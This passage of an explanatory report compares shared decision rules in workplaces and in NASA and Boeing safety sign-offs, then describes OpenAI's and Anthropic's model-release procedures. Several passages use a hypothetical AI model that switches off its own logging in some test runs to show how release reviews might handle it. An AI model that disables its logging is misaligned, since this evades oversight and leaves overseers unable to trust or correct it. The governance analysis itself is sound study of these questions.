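Roles at Zappos became more precise and far more numerous. Lee and Edmondson report that within two years the average employee went from one role to 7.4. Each employee had 100 "people points" to divide among circles, and those who could not place enough of them had to find another circle. After Zappos reorganised this process, they had two weeks to find one or leave the company. Holacracy had no method for setting pay, so Zappos invented one based on badges for skills. An employee might know exactly what each role required but not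 which to put first, or what it would pay next year.

Holacracy also allowed a decision that the old system would probably have blocked. An employee wanted to allow dogs in the office. The chief of staff told Reingold that previously anyone could have stopped this by citing allergies or fear. Under holacracy, people had to ask whether the idea was safe enough to try, and it went ahead although Hsieh opposed it. Dogs had to pass a behaviour test, and people with allergies could declare dog-free zones. In this small case the consent rule worked faster than unanimity, but it depended on the company being able to reverse the decision. HolacracyOne acknowledges a slight bias towards experimentation, which would be a poor default for releasing a model that anyone can download.

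Zappos later retreated. Groth (2020), in *Zappos has quietly backed away from holacracy*, reported that the company had brought managers back.

Medium, a publishing website, adopted holacracy in 2012 and dropped it in March 2016. It had spent thousands of dollars on consultants and special software, according to The Meridian Star's *Why is it so hard to change how we manage ourselves?* (2016). Reingold (2016), in *Management Changes at Medium*, quotes Medium's head of operations, Andy Doyle, who denied that the system had failed but said it "was getting in the way of the work". Doyle said Medium gave it up because large projects were hard to coordinate across teams, record-keeping took too much time, and holacracy's public image had become a distraction. His account is fairly credible because he worked at the company and had little reason to make its earlier choice look bad. He gave no figures,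 though, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

*Beyond the Holacracy Hype* (Bernstein, Bunch, Canner and Lee, 2016) argues that both enthusiasts and critics of self-management exaggerate, and that most companies should use parts of it where they need to adapt quickly and keep more conventional management where they need reliability. Bunch led the change to self-management at Zappos, so he had a reason to judge it favourably. Nonprofit Quarterly summarises complaints from the article that non-profit organisations share: self-management takes time away from the work, the system is hard to learn, and people have too many roles. Release decisions require both adaptability and reliability, but a developer that has to choose should probably prefer reliability when it decides whether a model is dangerous.

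None of the well-known self-managing companies shared every decision. Lee and Edmondson compare Zappos and Valve with Morning Star, a tomato processor where employees negotiate written contracts with each other about their duties:

| Decision | Zappos | Morning Star | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to do the work | Each employee | Each employee | Each employee |
| How to organise it | Work groups, by consent | Contracts between colleagues; some matters, the chief executive | Project teams |
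| Hiring and firing | Human resources and senior staff | Work groups, usually after consulting influential colleagues | Chief executive has the last word |
| Company strategy | Chief executive | Chief executive | Mostly employees' choice of projects; occasionally executives |

At two of the three organisations, the chief executive kept control of the decisions most like launching a major AI model. Their experience with self-management therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if staff voted on launches.

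### When every party must agree

Holacracy has a procedure for getting past an objection. Where any party can simply veto a change, a bad arrangement can last for decades. The political scientist Scharpf (1988) explained why in *The Joint-Decision Trap*. His main examples were German federalism, in which the federal government runs some policies jointly with the states, and the European Community.

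The trap arises when a central body needs its members' consent to act and the members must agree unanimously or nearly so. If they fail to agree before a joint policy exists, each can go its own way, but once a policy exists, it stays in force until they agree to change it. Any member that benefits from the policy can therefore keep it by refusing to agree, even if it no longer suits the others. For instance, when the European Community's farm subsidies were producing large surpluses, governments whose farmers gained from high prices had a strong incentive to resist cuts. The frustrated members also cannot switch to majority voting, because that change needs everyone's agreement.

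Members can sometimes win over a member that objects by offering it something in return. Scharpf thought they could also reach good decisions if they treated the matter as a common problem instead of haggling over each party's share. But this requires members to trust each other, and a member that gains from delay has little reason to do so.

The United States had a rule of this kind in the 1780s. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money but could not tax, and an amendment needed the consent of every state legislature. In February 1781, while the country was still at war and the treasury was nearly empty, Congress asked for the power to collect a 5% duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in November 1782, partly because the duty would fall heavily on states that lived by trade, and Virginia then withdrew its consent. In June 1783 unpaid soldiers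 surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress met, and Congress fled to New Jersey. A second request for import duties failed because New York would agree only on its own terms. The states finally bypassed the rule with the Constitution of 1787, which took effect once nine of them had ratified it. Rhode Island joined last, in 1790.

Rhode Island understood the proposal and voted against it, as it had the right to do. This failure therefore came directly from sharing the decision right, not from unclear roles or bad meetings.

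A safety board could have the same problem after a release. If withdrawing a model also requires unanimity, one member can keep it on sale after new test results have persuaded all the others to withdraw it. The board could avoid this by granting approvals that expire after six months unless it unanimously renews them. Any member could then end a release by voting against renewal, but no member could extend it alone.

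### Employees on company boards

German companies have shared power with employees for decades under a less demanding rule. Large German companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. In many companies, employees choose a third of the supervisory board's members. Economists have long worried that this would discourage investment, because once the owners had paid for a new factory, employees could use their seats to claim more of what it earned.

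*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a German reform to test the effects of giving employees seats on company boards. Until August 1994, German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the seats, whatever their size. The reform exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept the requirement for most existing ones. Two similar companies founded a few months apart could therefore have permanently different boards solely because of their founding dates. The researchers compared companies founded before and after the change, and checked their results against another type of company whose rules had not changed.

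Companies with employees on the board invested more and had larger capital stocks, both in total and relative to their workforce. They outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers. The researchers found no rise in wages beyond what other firms paid for similar workers, and no clear effect on profits or borrowing costs. They suggest that regular contact on the board may help owners and employees agree on investment.

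This is stronger evidence than anything from Zappos or Medium, because the cut-off date rules out most other explanations. If employee seats had paralysed these boards, investment would probably have fallen. But the researchers did not measure how long decisions took or how many were mistaken. A third of the seats also gives employees information and a voice but too few votes to block a decision alone, so the study does not support a veto.

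In German companies with over 2,000 employees, employees generally hold half the seats on the supervisory board, and the law sets out how to break a tie. If a second vote is also tied, the chair, whom the shareholders' side can choose, has a casting vote. Employees can therefore force a second discussion, but they cannot stop a decision that the shareholders' side is determined to make.

### Worker co-operatives and self-managing nurses

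Members of a worker co-operative own the business and usually have one vote each. They elect a board, which appoints managers. If shared control made firms much slower, co-operatives should produce less and fail sooner than their competitors.

In *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms*, Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago (2012) found that French co-operatives were at least as productive as conventional firms. They estimated that conventional firms in several industries would produce more with the same staff and equipment if they organised production as the co-operatives did. In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail than Conventional Enterprises?*, Burdín (2014) used social security records to follow Uruguayan firms from 1997 to 2009. After leaving out the very smallest firms and allowing for differences in tax, he found that co-operatives' risk of closing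 at any given time was 29% lower than that of conventional firms.

Co-operatives may survive partly because their members accept pay cuts in bad times. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) found in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* that Italian co-operatives had lower and more variable wages than capitalist firms, but steadier employment. Members can inspect the accounts and vote out the board, so they have more reason to believe a cut is necessary.

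These studies cannot rule out self-selection. Workers who put their savings into a firm may be unusually committed, and co-operatives may form mainly where cooperation is easy. A firm can also survive without making safe products. Still, the evidence counts against the claim that shared control is unworkable. The co-operatives also follow Freeman's advice, since their members delegate daily decisions to managers who answer to the workers through an elected board.

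Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation founded in 2006, gives more of the daily decisions to its staff. Nurses work in teams of up to twelve, with no manager. Each team finds its own patients, plans their care, arranges the rota and recruits colleagues. A team that gets stuck can call a regional coach, who advises but has no power to decide. A small head office handles pay, contracts and billing, and its computer system lets teams compare their performance with that of other teams.

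*Home Care by Self-Governing Nursing Teams* (Gray, Sarnak and Burgers, 2015) reports that patients and nurses were highly satisfied and that Buurtzorg provided home care at a low cost, which its mix of patients did not explain. But when the consultants KPMG added what the same patients cost in hospitals, nursing homes and doctors' fees, the total was about average for the Netherlands. Some of the saving in home care may therefore have been offset by higher costs elsewhere. Buurtzorg grew from one team to several hundred without adding layers of management, which is evidence that self-management can work beyond a small scale.

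Its teams make many decisions about patients they know, and a mistake in one neighbourhood rarely affects another. They seldom need another team's agreement. Medium had difficulty with projects that crossed team boundaries, and a model launch involves nearly every team.

### Where the failures came from

The joint-decision trap is the clearest case of a failure caused by the decision right itself. Medium's trouble with large projects may be another, because when several teams can each choose their own course, someone has to spend time persuading them. An executive could have settled such disputes faster, but the decisions might not have been better.

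Many of the other problems had causes that a company could remove without taking the decision away from the group. Freeman's groups had never settled who was responsible for what. Zappos abolished managers before working out pay, and three major changes overlapped, although Hsieh told Reingold that, if anything, he should have moved faster. The severance offer encouraged experienced leaders to leave just as their colleagues were learning to work without them. Buurtzorg, by contrast, had coaches for teams in difficulty.

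Under HolacracyOne's constitution, an official deadline gives work priority over the circle's other work, but it doesn't require anyone to finish by that date whatever the consequences. The circle's lead can also change that priority. In a release review, this protects the tester from having to rush, but doesn't guarantee that she will finish before the launch. A company could make the launch wait for her results, which makes wrongly holding a release more likely, or name someone to decide without them if she is late, which makes wrongly approving one more likely.

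Authority is harder to share in an emergency. Lee and Edmondson cite research finding that organisations tend to concentrate authority during conflicts and crises, and they consider it an open question whether self-managing organisations can match the control and reliability of conventional ones. They suggest an experiment in which a company introduces self-management in some units but not others. Until someone runs it, a company that shares release decisions would be wise to agree beforehand on who may withdraw a model in an emergency.

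## What accident investigations found about sign-off and dissent

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA had cleared the flight through a chain of written approvals. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had argued against launching. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces, almost hour by hour, how their objection failed to reach the people who made the decision.

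### Challenger

Four levels had to approve a shuttle flight. Contractors certified their own parts in writing (Level IV), then NASA's project managers approved them (Level III), followed by the manager of the shuttle programme (Level II) and the associate administrator for space flight (Level I), who chaired a review about two weeks before launch. Formally, this was Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which one refusal at any level stops a project.

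Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Since December 1982, NASA had listed them as parts that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if they failed. In July 1985, after a flight on which hot gas had damaged a secondary seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall center, put a constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Nobody at Levels I or II knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the commission found that the readiness paperwork for Challenger, which was several inches thick, did not mention the problem.

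On the afternoon of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer in Utah, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). That evening they held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is stiff and slow to close a gap. The coldest launch so far, with the seals at 53°F (12°C), had let more soot past them than a launch at 75°F. But the warmer launch had leaked too, and Boisjoly couldn't quantify the risk when asked. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

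George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the data, and people in the room with him in Florida heard him complain that such a rule might delay the shuttle until April. Joe Kilminster, who signed for the boosters at Thiokol, then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

The private meeting lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers then made the decision. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his mind. At about eleven o'clock Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

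Within the hour, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. They told him that bad weather might keep the recovery ships from reaching the boosters after they fell into the sea. They did not mention the seals. By the next morning, knowledge of the objection was distributed as follows:

| Official | Place in the chain | What he knew |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Moore | Level I | Nothing |
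| Arnold Aldrich | Level II | Nothing |
| Gene Thomas | Launch director | Nothing |
| Reinartz and Mulloy | Level III | Thiokol's first recommendation and its reversal, but not what happened in the private meeting |
| William Lucas, head of Marshall | Outside the chain | Some people at Thiokol had been worried, and the matter was settled |
| Joe Kilminster | Level IV, contractor | Everything |

Thiokol effectively had a veto that night because Hardy had said he would not overrule the company. Kilminster could probably have stopped the launch by repeating his first answer. The commission concluded that he gave up the veto because Thiokol wanted to accommodate a major customer, though Mason told investigators that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. A veto is less effective when its holder depends for business on the party seeking approval.

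The burden of proof had also reversed. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready, but that evening he felt he had to prove they would fail. He couldn't, because seals had leaked before without destroying a shuttle. The tester who saw a model switch off its logging in 3 of 40 runs would be in the same position if her company would release the model on schedule unless she could prove it was dangerous.

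Kilminster's signature then made the dispute look settled. Lucas testified that he did not pass on the engineers' concern because he had seen a signed document saying the cold would not matter. Boisjoly told the commission that he accepted the managers' right to hear engineers and then decide, but in a later essay, *Ethical Decisions*, he attacks the private meeting as an unethical forum. NASA could not hear the meeting, so nobody outside Thiokol's Utah offices knew that the engineers there still objected.

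Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation, and the commission thought a launch highly unlikely if the people in charge had known everything. But Thomas was speaking after seven people had died, when few officials would have said anything else. Mulloy and Reinartz had heard the recommendation and still favoured launching. Telling Moore and Aldrich would have given two more people the chance to refuse, but they might still have approved the launch.

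### Vaughan's rival account

The commission blamed Marshall's managers for keeping a known danger to themselves. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, that interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that people at NASA mostly followed the rules and that doing so led to the disaster.

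Shuttle seals came back damaged, engineers studied the damage and judged it tolerable, the next flight returned safely, and slightly worse damage then seemed tolerable too. Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. Both it and her companion idea, structural secrecy, can occur without anyone lying. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes structural secrecy as a lack of communication within the agency's layers of administration.

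Some of the testimony supports her. Mulloy said that no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the seals, so he had no rule to waive and no reason to take the dispute above Level III. Aldrich later learned that the booster project had not classified seal erosion as an anomaly, and only anomalies generated reports that would have reached his office. But Aldrich also testified that the rules required managers to bring critical problems to him and, through him, to Moore. Mulloy and Reinartz complied with that rule only if they sincerely believed that Thiokol's reversal had removed the problem, and although they may have, it also suited them to believe it.

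The two accounts lead to different remedies. If managers hid a danger, NASA needed more honest managers. But if they had gradually stopped seeing it as a danger, their replacements would probably have done the same, so NASA needed somebody outside the project to decide what counted as normal. An AI developer could also gradually stop seeing a danger. If one model switches off its logging in 1 run of 40 and nothing bad follows, the developer may see 3 such runs in the next model as a familiar quirk.

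### Columbia

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle because of a problem that had come to seem normal. On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. As Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing another seven astronauts.

In October 2002, foam from a shuttle's external tank hit one of its boosters. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this was the first foam loss from that part of the tank that NASA did not classify as an anomaly. NASA instead listed it as an "action" due after the next launch, and managers at a meeting accepted an argument that the foam did not threaten safety. Linda Ham, who later chaired the mission management team for Columbia's flight, attended the meeting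 and did not question the argument, though she called it "lousy" during that flight.

Engineers who saw film of the foam hitting Columbia wanted military satellites to photograph the wing. Investigators counted three separate requests and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, but NASA never obtained the pictures. Spaceflight Now's *Ham overcome by emotion when describing anguish* (2003) reports that Ham said no formal request had reached her and her team had never discussed one in its meetings. The Seattle Times' *NASA vows to change its culture of silence* (2003) reports that she heard of a possible request six days into the flight and spent a day trying unsuccessfully to find out who had made it.

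The engineers assessing the damage had an unclear assignment and little direct contact with Ham's team, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered the most compelling reason communication was so poor. Managers at Thiokol had heard the objection and overruled it, but the Columbia engineers' question never became a formal item that somebody had to answer. NASA could therefore leave it unanswered without anyone clearly refusing.

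Ham was also responsible for preparing the shuttle mission after Columbia's, and the investigation board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned its implications for that launch. If the foam was dangerous, NASA might have to postpone the launch. The agency had no slack left in its plan to deliver a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, a date that headquarters had put on a countdown screensaver for its staff. Even if nobody weighed the schedule against the seven astronauts' lives, having both jobs gave Ham a reason to hope that the foam was harmless.

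Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia accident investigation, told a Senate hearing that the fault lay with NASA's system and that there was "not one person responsible". CBS News reports that Senator John McCain was infuriated and replied that machines do not make such decisions. Both had a point. Firing one manager would have left the deadlines and unclear assignments in place, but blaming the whole agency leaves nobody to answer for the decision.

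### A technical authority outside the programme

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to NASA's head and had authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office, but its chief never had that authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA still had not fixed it by 2003, although NASA managers told investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble.

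The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority. Under the recommendation, published in Spaceflight Now, this body would set technical standards, be the only one able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told Warwick that the shuttle programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

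These powers would have stopped Mulloy from waiving his own launch constraint six times and the shuttle programme from reclassifying the October foam strike. The proposal applies Fama and Jensen's advice to separate the people who ratify a decision from those who carry it out. A single official could head the technical authority, so the proposal would not hand the decision to a committee. Its main purpose is to move certain sign-offs to people who gain nothing from a launch.

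But such people also lose nothing from a delay, so they have little reason to worry about holding a launch unnecessarily. In 2002 a task force had proposed a stronger arrangement, in which NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety office would each hold a "key" to a launch, so any of them could stop it. The investigation board thought this imperfect, but agreed that an independent body needed the power to halt launch preparations.

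### Boeing 737 MAX

Even independent signers can miss a danger if each examines only one part of it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking and grant some approvals on its behalf. Jensen and Meckling's argument about knowledge supports this arrangement, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. But those engineers worked for the company seeking approval. The FAA kept the formal authority, while much of the real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, passed to Boeing.

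The House Transportation Committee published its conclusions in 2020 after an 18-month investigation. In a passage quoted by Good Morning America, it accuses Boeing of failing to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. As with the O-rings and the foam, the problem's classification determined who would look at it, and the people who classified it had a reason to prefer the milder category.

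During development, Boeing made MCAS much stronger, raising the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. FAA staff involved in test flights knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed later said they had not known. Each group could therefore approve its own part without seeing the combined effect of a stronger system, its reliance on a single sensor, and pilots who had never heard of it. A joint meeting might have brought these facts together, although the hidden-profile experiments suggest that people often fail to mention what only they know.

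The committee's report has a political slant to allow for. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* notes that Democratic staff wrote it. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, conceded that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades, and most of the aircraft it approved that way did not have a comparable flaw. The crashes show that delegation can hide a fatal fault, but not how often it does or whether FAA staff working alone would have found this one.

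### STS-121: a launch over recorded objections

In June 2006 NASA's leaders again had to decide whether to launch a shuttle against the advice of technical experts. This time the objections reached the person who decided, and the experts put them in writing.

The flight was STS-121, by the shuttle Discovery. After the Columbia accident, NASA had removed the piece of foam that caused it, and later another large section that had shed a one-pound chunk in 2005. That left 37 small foam ramps, which kept ice from forming on brackets along the fuel tank. A new ramp design had done worse than the old one in a wind tunnel. Engineers were divided, and in April NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, announced that the next few flights would use the old ramps while work on a better design continued, SpaceNews reported.

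Engineers rated the shuttle's foam ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning they thought foam from a ramp would probably cause catastrophic damage over about a hundred flights (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). NASA planned only about 17 more flights. If "probable" means a 50% chance over a hundred flights, the risk is about 0.7% per flight and 11% over 17. NASA officially called this category unacceptable, and no shuttle had ever flown with a part in it.

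The readiness review for STS-121 took two days, in a room that held about 250 people, and ended with a vote by about 20 senior officials. Kestenbaum (2006) reports that two of them voted "no go": Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer. According to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006), a lower-ranking propulsion group drawn from three NASA centres had also called the risk unacceptable.

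O'Connor and Scolese crossed out the statement that they concurred with the launch on the certificate that officials sign before a flight. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reproduces what they wrote instead. Both wrote that they were "no go" because NASA might lose the shuttle, and that they did not intend to appeal. O'Connor added that he concurred with proceeding now that Griffin had accepted the risk. He later admitted that the two statements looked contradictory, but explained that the risk was too great for the shuttle programme to accept on its own and that his vote ensured the decision went to the top of the agency.

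Griffin gave his reasons at a press conference on the day the review ended, transcribed in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006). The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had never caused the loss of a vehicle. He thought the computer models were too pessimistic because they predicted more damage than flights had shown, but he admitted that the mismatch also meant NASA did not fully understand the foam. His colleague Bill Gerstenmaier argued that a hasty redesign could make matters worse, and that cameras on the flight might show how the foam came off.

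Griffin also had to finish the space station before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. He feared that waiting would leave NASA with as many as six flights in the last year, creating the schedule pressure that investigators had criticised after Columbia. He said it was his job to worry about that, not O'Connor's or Scolese's. He rejected a rule that the shuttle would fly only if everyone agreed, arguing that NASA would then need no administrator.

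The most important reason was that the crew had a fallback. Falling foam could not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, where the astronauts could inspect it. If they found serious damage they couldn't repair, they would stay on the space station, which could support them for about 82 days. NASA would decide on a rescue by about the tenth day, and a second shuttle, Atlantis, could launch some six weeks later, leaving about a month to spare. Russian capsules were another option. O'Connor and Scolese both accepted that this made the risk to the crew tolerable, although they still thought the risk to the shuttle was too high.

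The fallback was a rescue by Atlantis, which would have had the same foam ramps. O'Connor told Harwood that NASA would not have time to change them before a rescue. If foam had crippled Discovery, NASA would have had to launch a second crew with the part that had just failed. The shuttle and its rescue vehicle could fail for the same reason, just as reviewers who have all read the same report can make the same mistake.

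Griffin's role is also open to criticism. He had announced in April that the ramps would stay, and in June any dissenter would have appealed to him, so he was in effect reviewing his own decision. His argument from 114 flights resembles the reliance on past success that the Columbia investigators had condemned. But he limited the argument to a few flights, and he told reporters what he did not know.

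Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and landed safely on 17 July, but its safe return was almost no evidence of who was right. The shuttle had a 99.3% chance of returning if the risk of losing it was 0.7%, as in the calculation above, and a 99.9% chance if the risk was 0.1%. Someone who thought these two risks equally likely before the flight should have put the probability of the lower one at 50.1% afterwards. For the same reason, six safe flights under Mulloy's waivers were poor evidence that the O-rings were safe.

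The decision is easier to judge by what Griffin knew and did beforehand. He heard the objections directly from the people who held them, gave reasons that others could check, and had a plan for the crew if he was wrong. This does not make it certain that he should have launched. O'Connor and Scolese could not block the launch, but they could make clear that their signatures did not mean they agreed with it. If the foam had destroyed Discovery, everybody would have known who had accepted the risk, who had advised against it and why.

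### How much accident reports can prove

Investigators choose their cases by outcome. NASA had lost two of its 113 shuttle missions by the end of Columbia's last flight, and those two received by far the most thorough investigations. In both, engineers' warnings failed to reach senior managers. If this happened on half of all missions and had no effect on safety, there would still be a one-in-four chance of finding it in both accidents. To find out whether blocked warnings make accidents more likely, someone would have to look just as hard for them in the flights that returned safely.

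The Columbia investigators partly addressed this by studying three organisations that manage high risks successfully. Such comparisons help, but an organisation with a good record may have been lucky so far, as NASA seems to have been in 1985.

Knowing the outcome also changes how the evidence looks. The night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly had two leaks at different temperatures and no figure for the risk. To a reader who knows what happened, his soot marks are an obvious warning. After the first, shorter call that afternoon, one Marshall manager thought Thiokol wanted a delay and another, Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions. Sean O'Keefe, who ran NASA when Columbia was lost, told senators that managers had made a wrong judgement and that "Looking back on this, the clarity is there". He had an interest in saying so, but hindsight does make warnings look clearer.

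The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against another common mistake, which is to find the part that broke, blame the person closest to it and stop there. The board concluded that NASA's history and culture were as much to blame as the foam. That conclusion is harder to test than a finding about a broken part, because tight budgets, deadlines and overconfidence are also common in organisations that never have a disaster. The board's agreement with Vaughan about Challenger is not independent support for her theory, because she largely wrote the report's chapter comparing the two accidents.

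Accident reports are much better at establishing who knew what than at comparing ways of making decisions. The Rogers Commission could question everyone on the teleconference and check their answers against faxes and charts. Reinartz confirmed under questioning that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II, although admitting this was against his interest. One such case is enough to prove that a chain of signatures can hide a serious objection from the people at the top. It does not settle whether a committee would have done better, and the votes for STS-121 show that a large meeting and a single decider can work together.

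NASA's managers could not say how unusual those votes were. One who had attended reviews since the early 1990s thought this one was the most open, and another could recall just one earlier "no go", from a manager responsible for a single subsystem. They were speaking to reporters, and the agency wanted to show it had changed. A count of written objections from every launch, compared with the problems that followed, including minor ones, would be better evidence than the managers' memories or two disasters.

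## Who decides on paper at AI developers

Before the shuttle flight STS-121, about 20 officials voted and one administrator decided. OpenAI's written procedure for releasing models is similar. A group of senior staff examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. At Anthropic, two further bodies have to agree in some cases.

Both companies set out their procedures in a frontier safety framework, a published policy for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assess twelve companies that have published one. Most of the team works for SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management.

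The table compares the two procedures. The Trust is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed so that its members have no financial interest in the company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | Staff, in Risk Reports on all deployed models |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders | Outside reviewers, whom the Trust must approve |
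| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer (2025 policy); since 2026, the board and the Trust must also approve some decisions |
| Who can overrule | Board of directors | Board and Trust, where the policy requires their approval |
| What the company publishes | Test results and its reasons for major releases | Risk Reports and safety goals |

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are harder to place in such a table. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers' frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

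### How a model passes through OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) summarises. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 2025 and covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

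The framework tracks three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to stop developing a model that reaches Critical until it has specified those safeguards.

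Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any important limits to the information.

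The group can then recommend the release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest changes. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 revision, describes the question as whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". The recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, who may accept or reject it.

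The tester who saw a model switch off its own logging in 3 of 40 runs found behaviour of a kind that OpenAI calls "Undermining Safeguards". OpenAI treats it as a subject for research, with no threshold of its own. If the model had already reached the High threshold in a category such as cyberattacks, the company would have to show that its safeguards worked despite the behaviour, and the advisory group could ask for the two weeks of testing she wanted. If the model was below High in every category, the framework would not require the company to show this, and she would need some other part of the company to stop the launch.

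### What the advisory group may decide for itself

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair has the final say on the group's decisions. The framework sets no quorum, majority or other voting rule, so the calculations about two approvals out of three, or four out of five, do not apply. If eight of nine members opposed a release and the chair favoured it, the group could still recommend the release.

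Leadership can also act without the group. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so it cannot hold up a decision by failing to reach one. Without this rule, a group of busy people could delay an urgent decision, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, by not meeting. The framework provides a fast track for emergencies, in which the group handles a report urgently and the chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

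But the rule also applies outside emergencies and to decisions that don't make a model safer. A chief executive who expected an unwelcome recommendation could decide before it arrived. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require leadership to explain in writing why it went ahead without the group's advice. A narrower rule could let leadership act alone to hold a model back, but require it to wait a fixed number of days for advice before releasing one.

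The group can decide some matters itself. It decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, approves the descriptions of how each kind of severe harm might happen, and can ask for deeper testing of models that may be close to the Critical threshold. These powers may matter more than its recommendation, because the Challenger, Columbia and 737 MAX accidents all involved a danger that somebody had put in too mild a category. An advisory group that settles doubtful classifications gives some protection against this, but only if somebody brings it those cases. If a model is below the High threshold, OpenAI normally requires no further safety measures for models derived from it, unless there is reason to think they are significantly more capable.

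Other parts of the framework favour release. The group commits to making its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. OpenAI may also lower its required safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

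After a major release, OpenAI publishes what it tested, the results for each kind of capability, and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact some of this. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public what the group recommended, so outsiders might never learn that the chief executive had overruled it. By contrast, anyone can compare an FDA committee's vote with the agency's decision.

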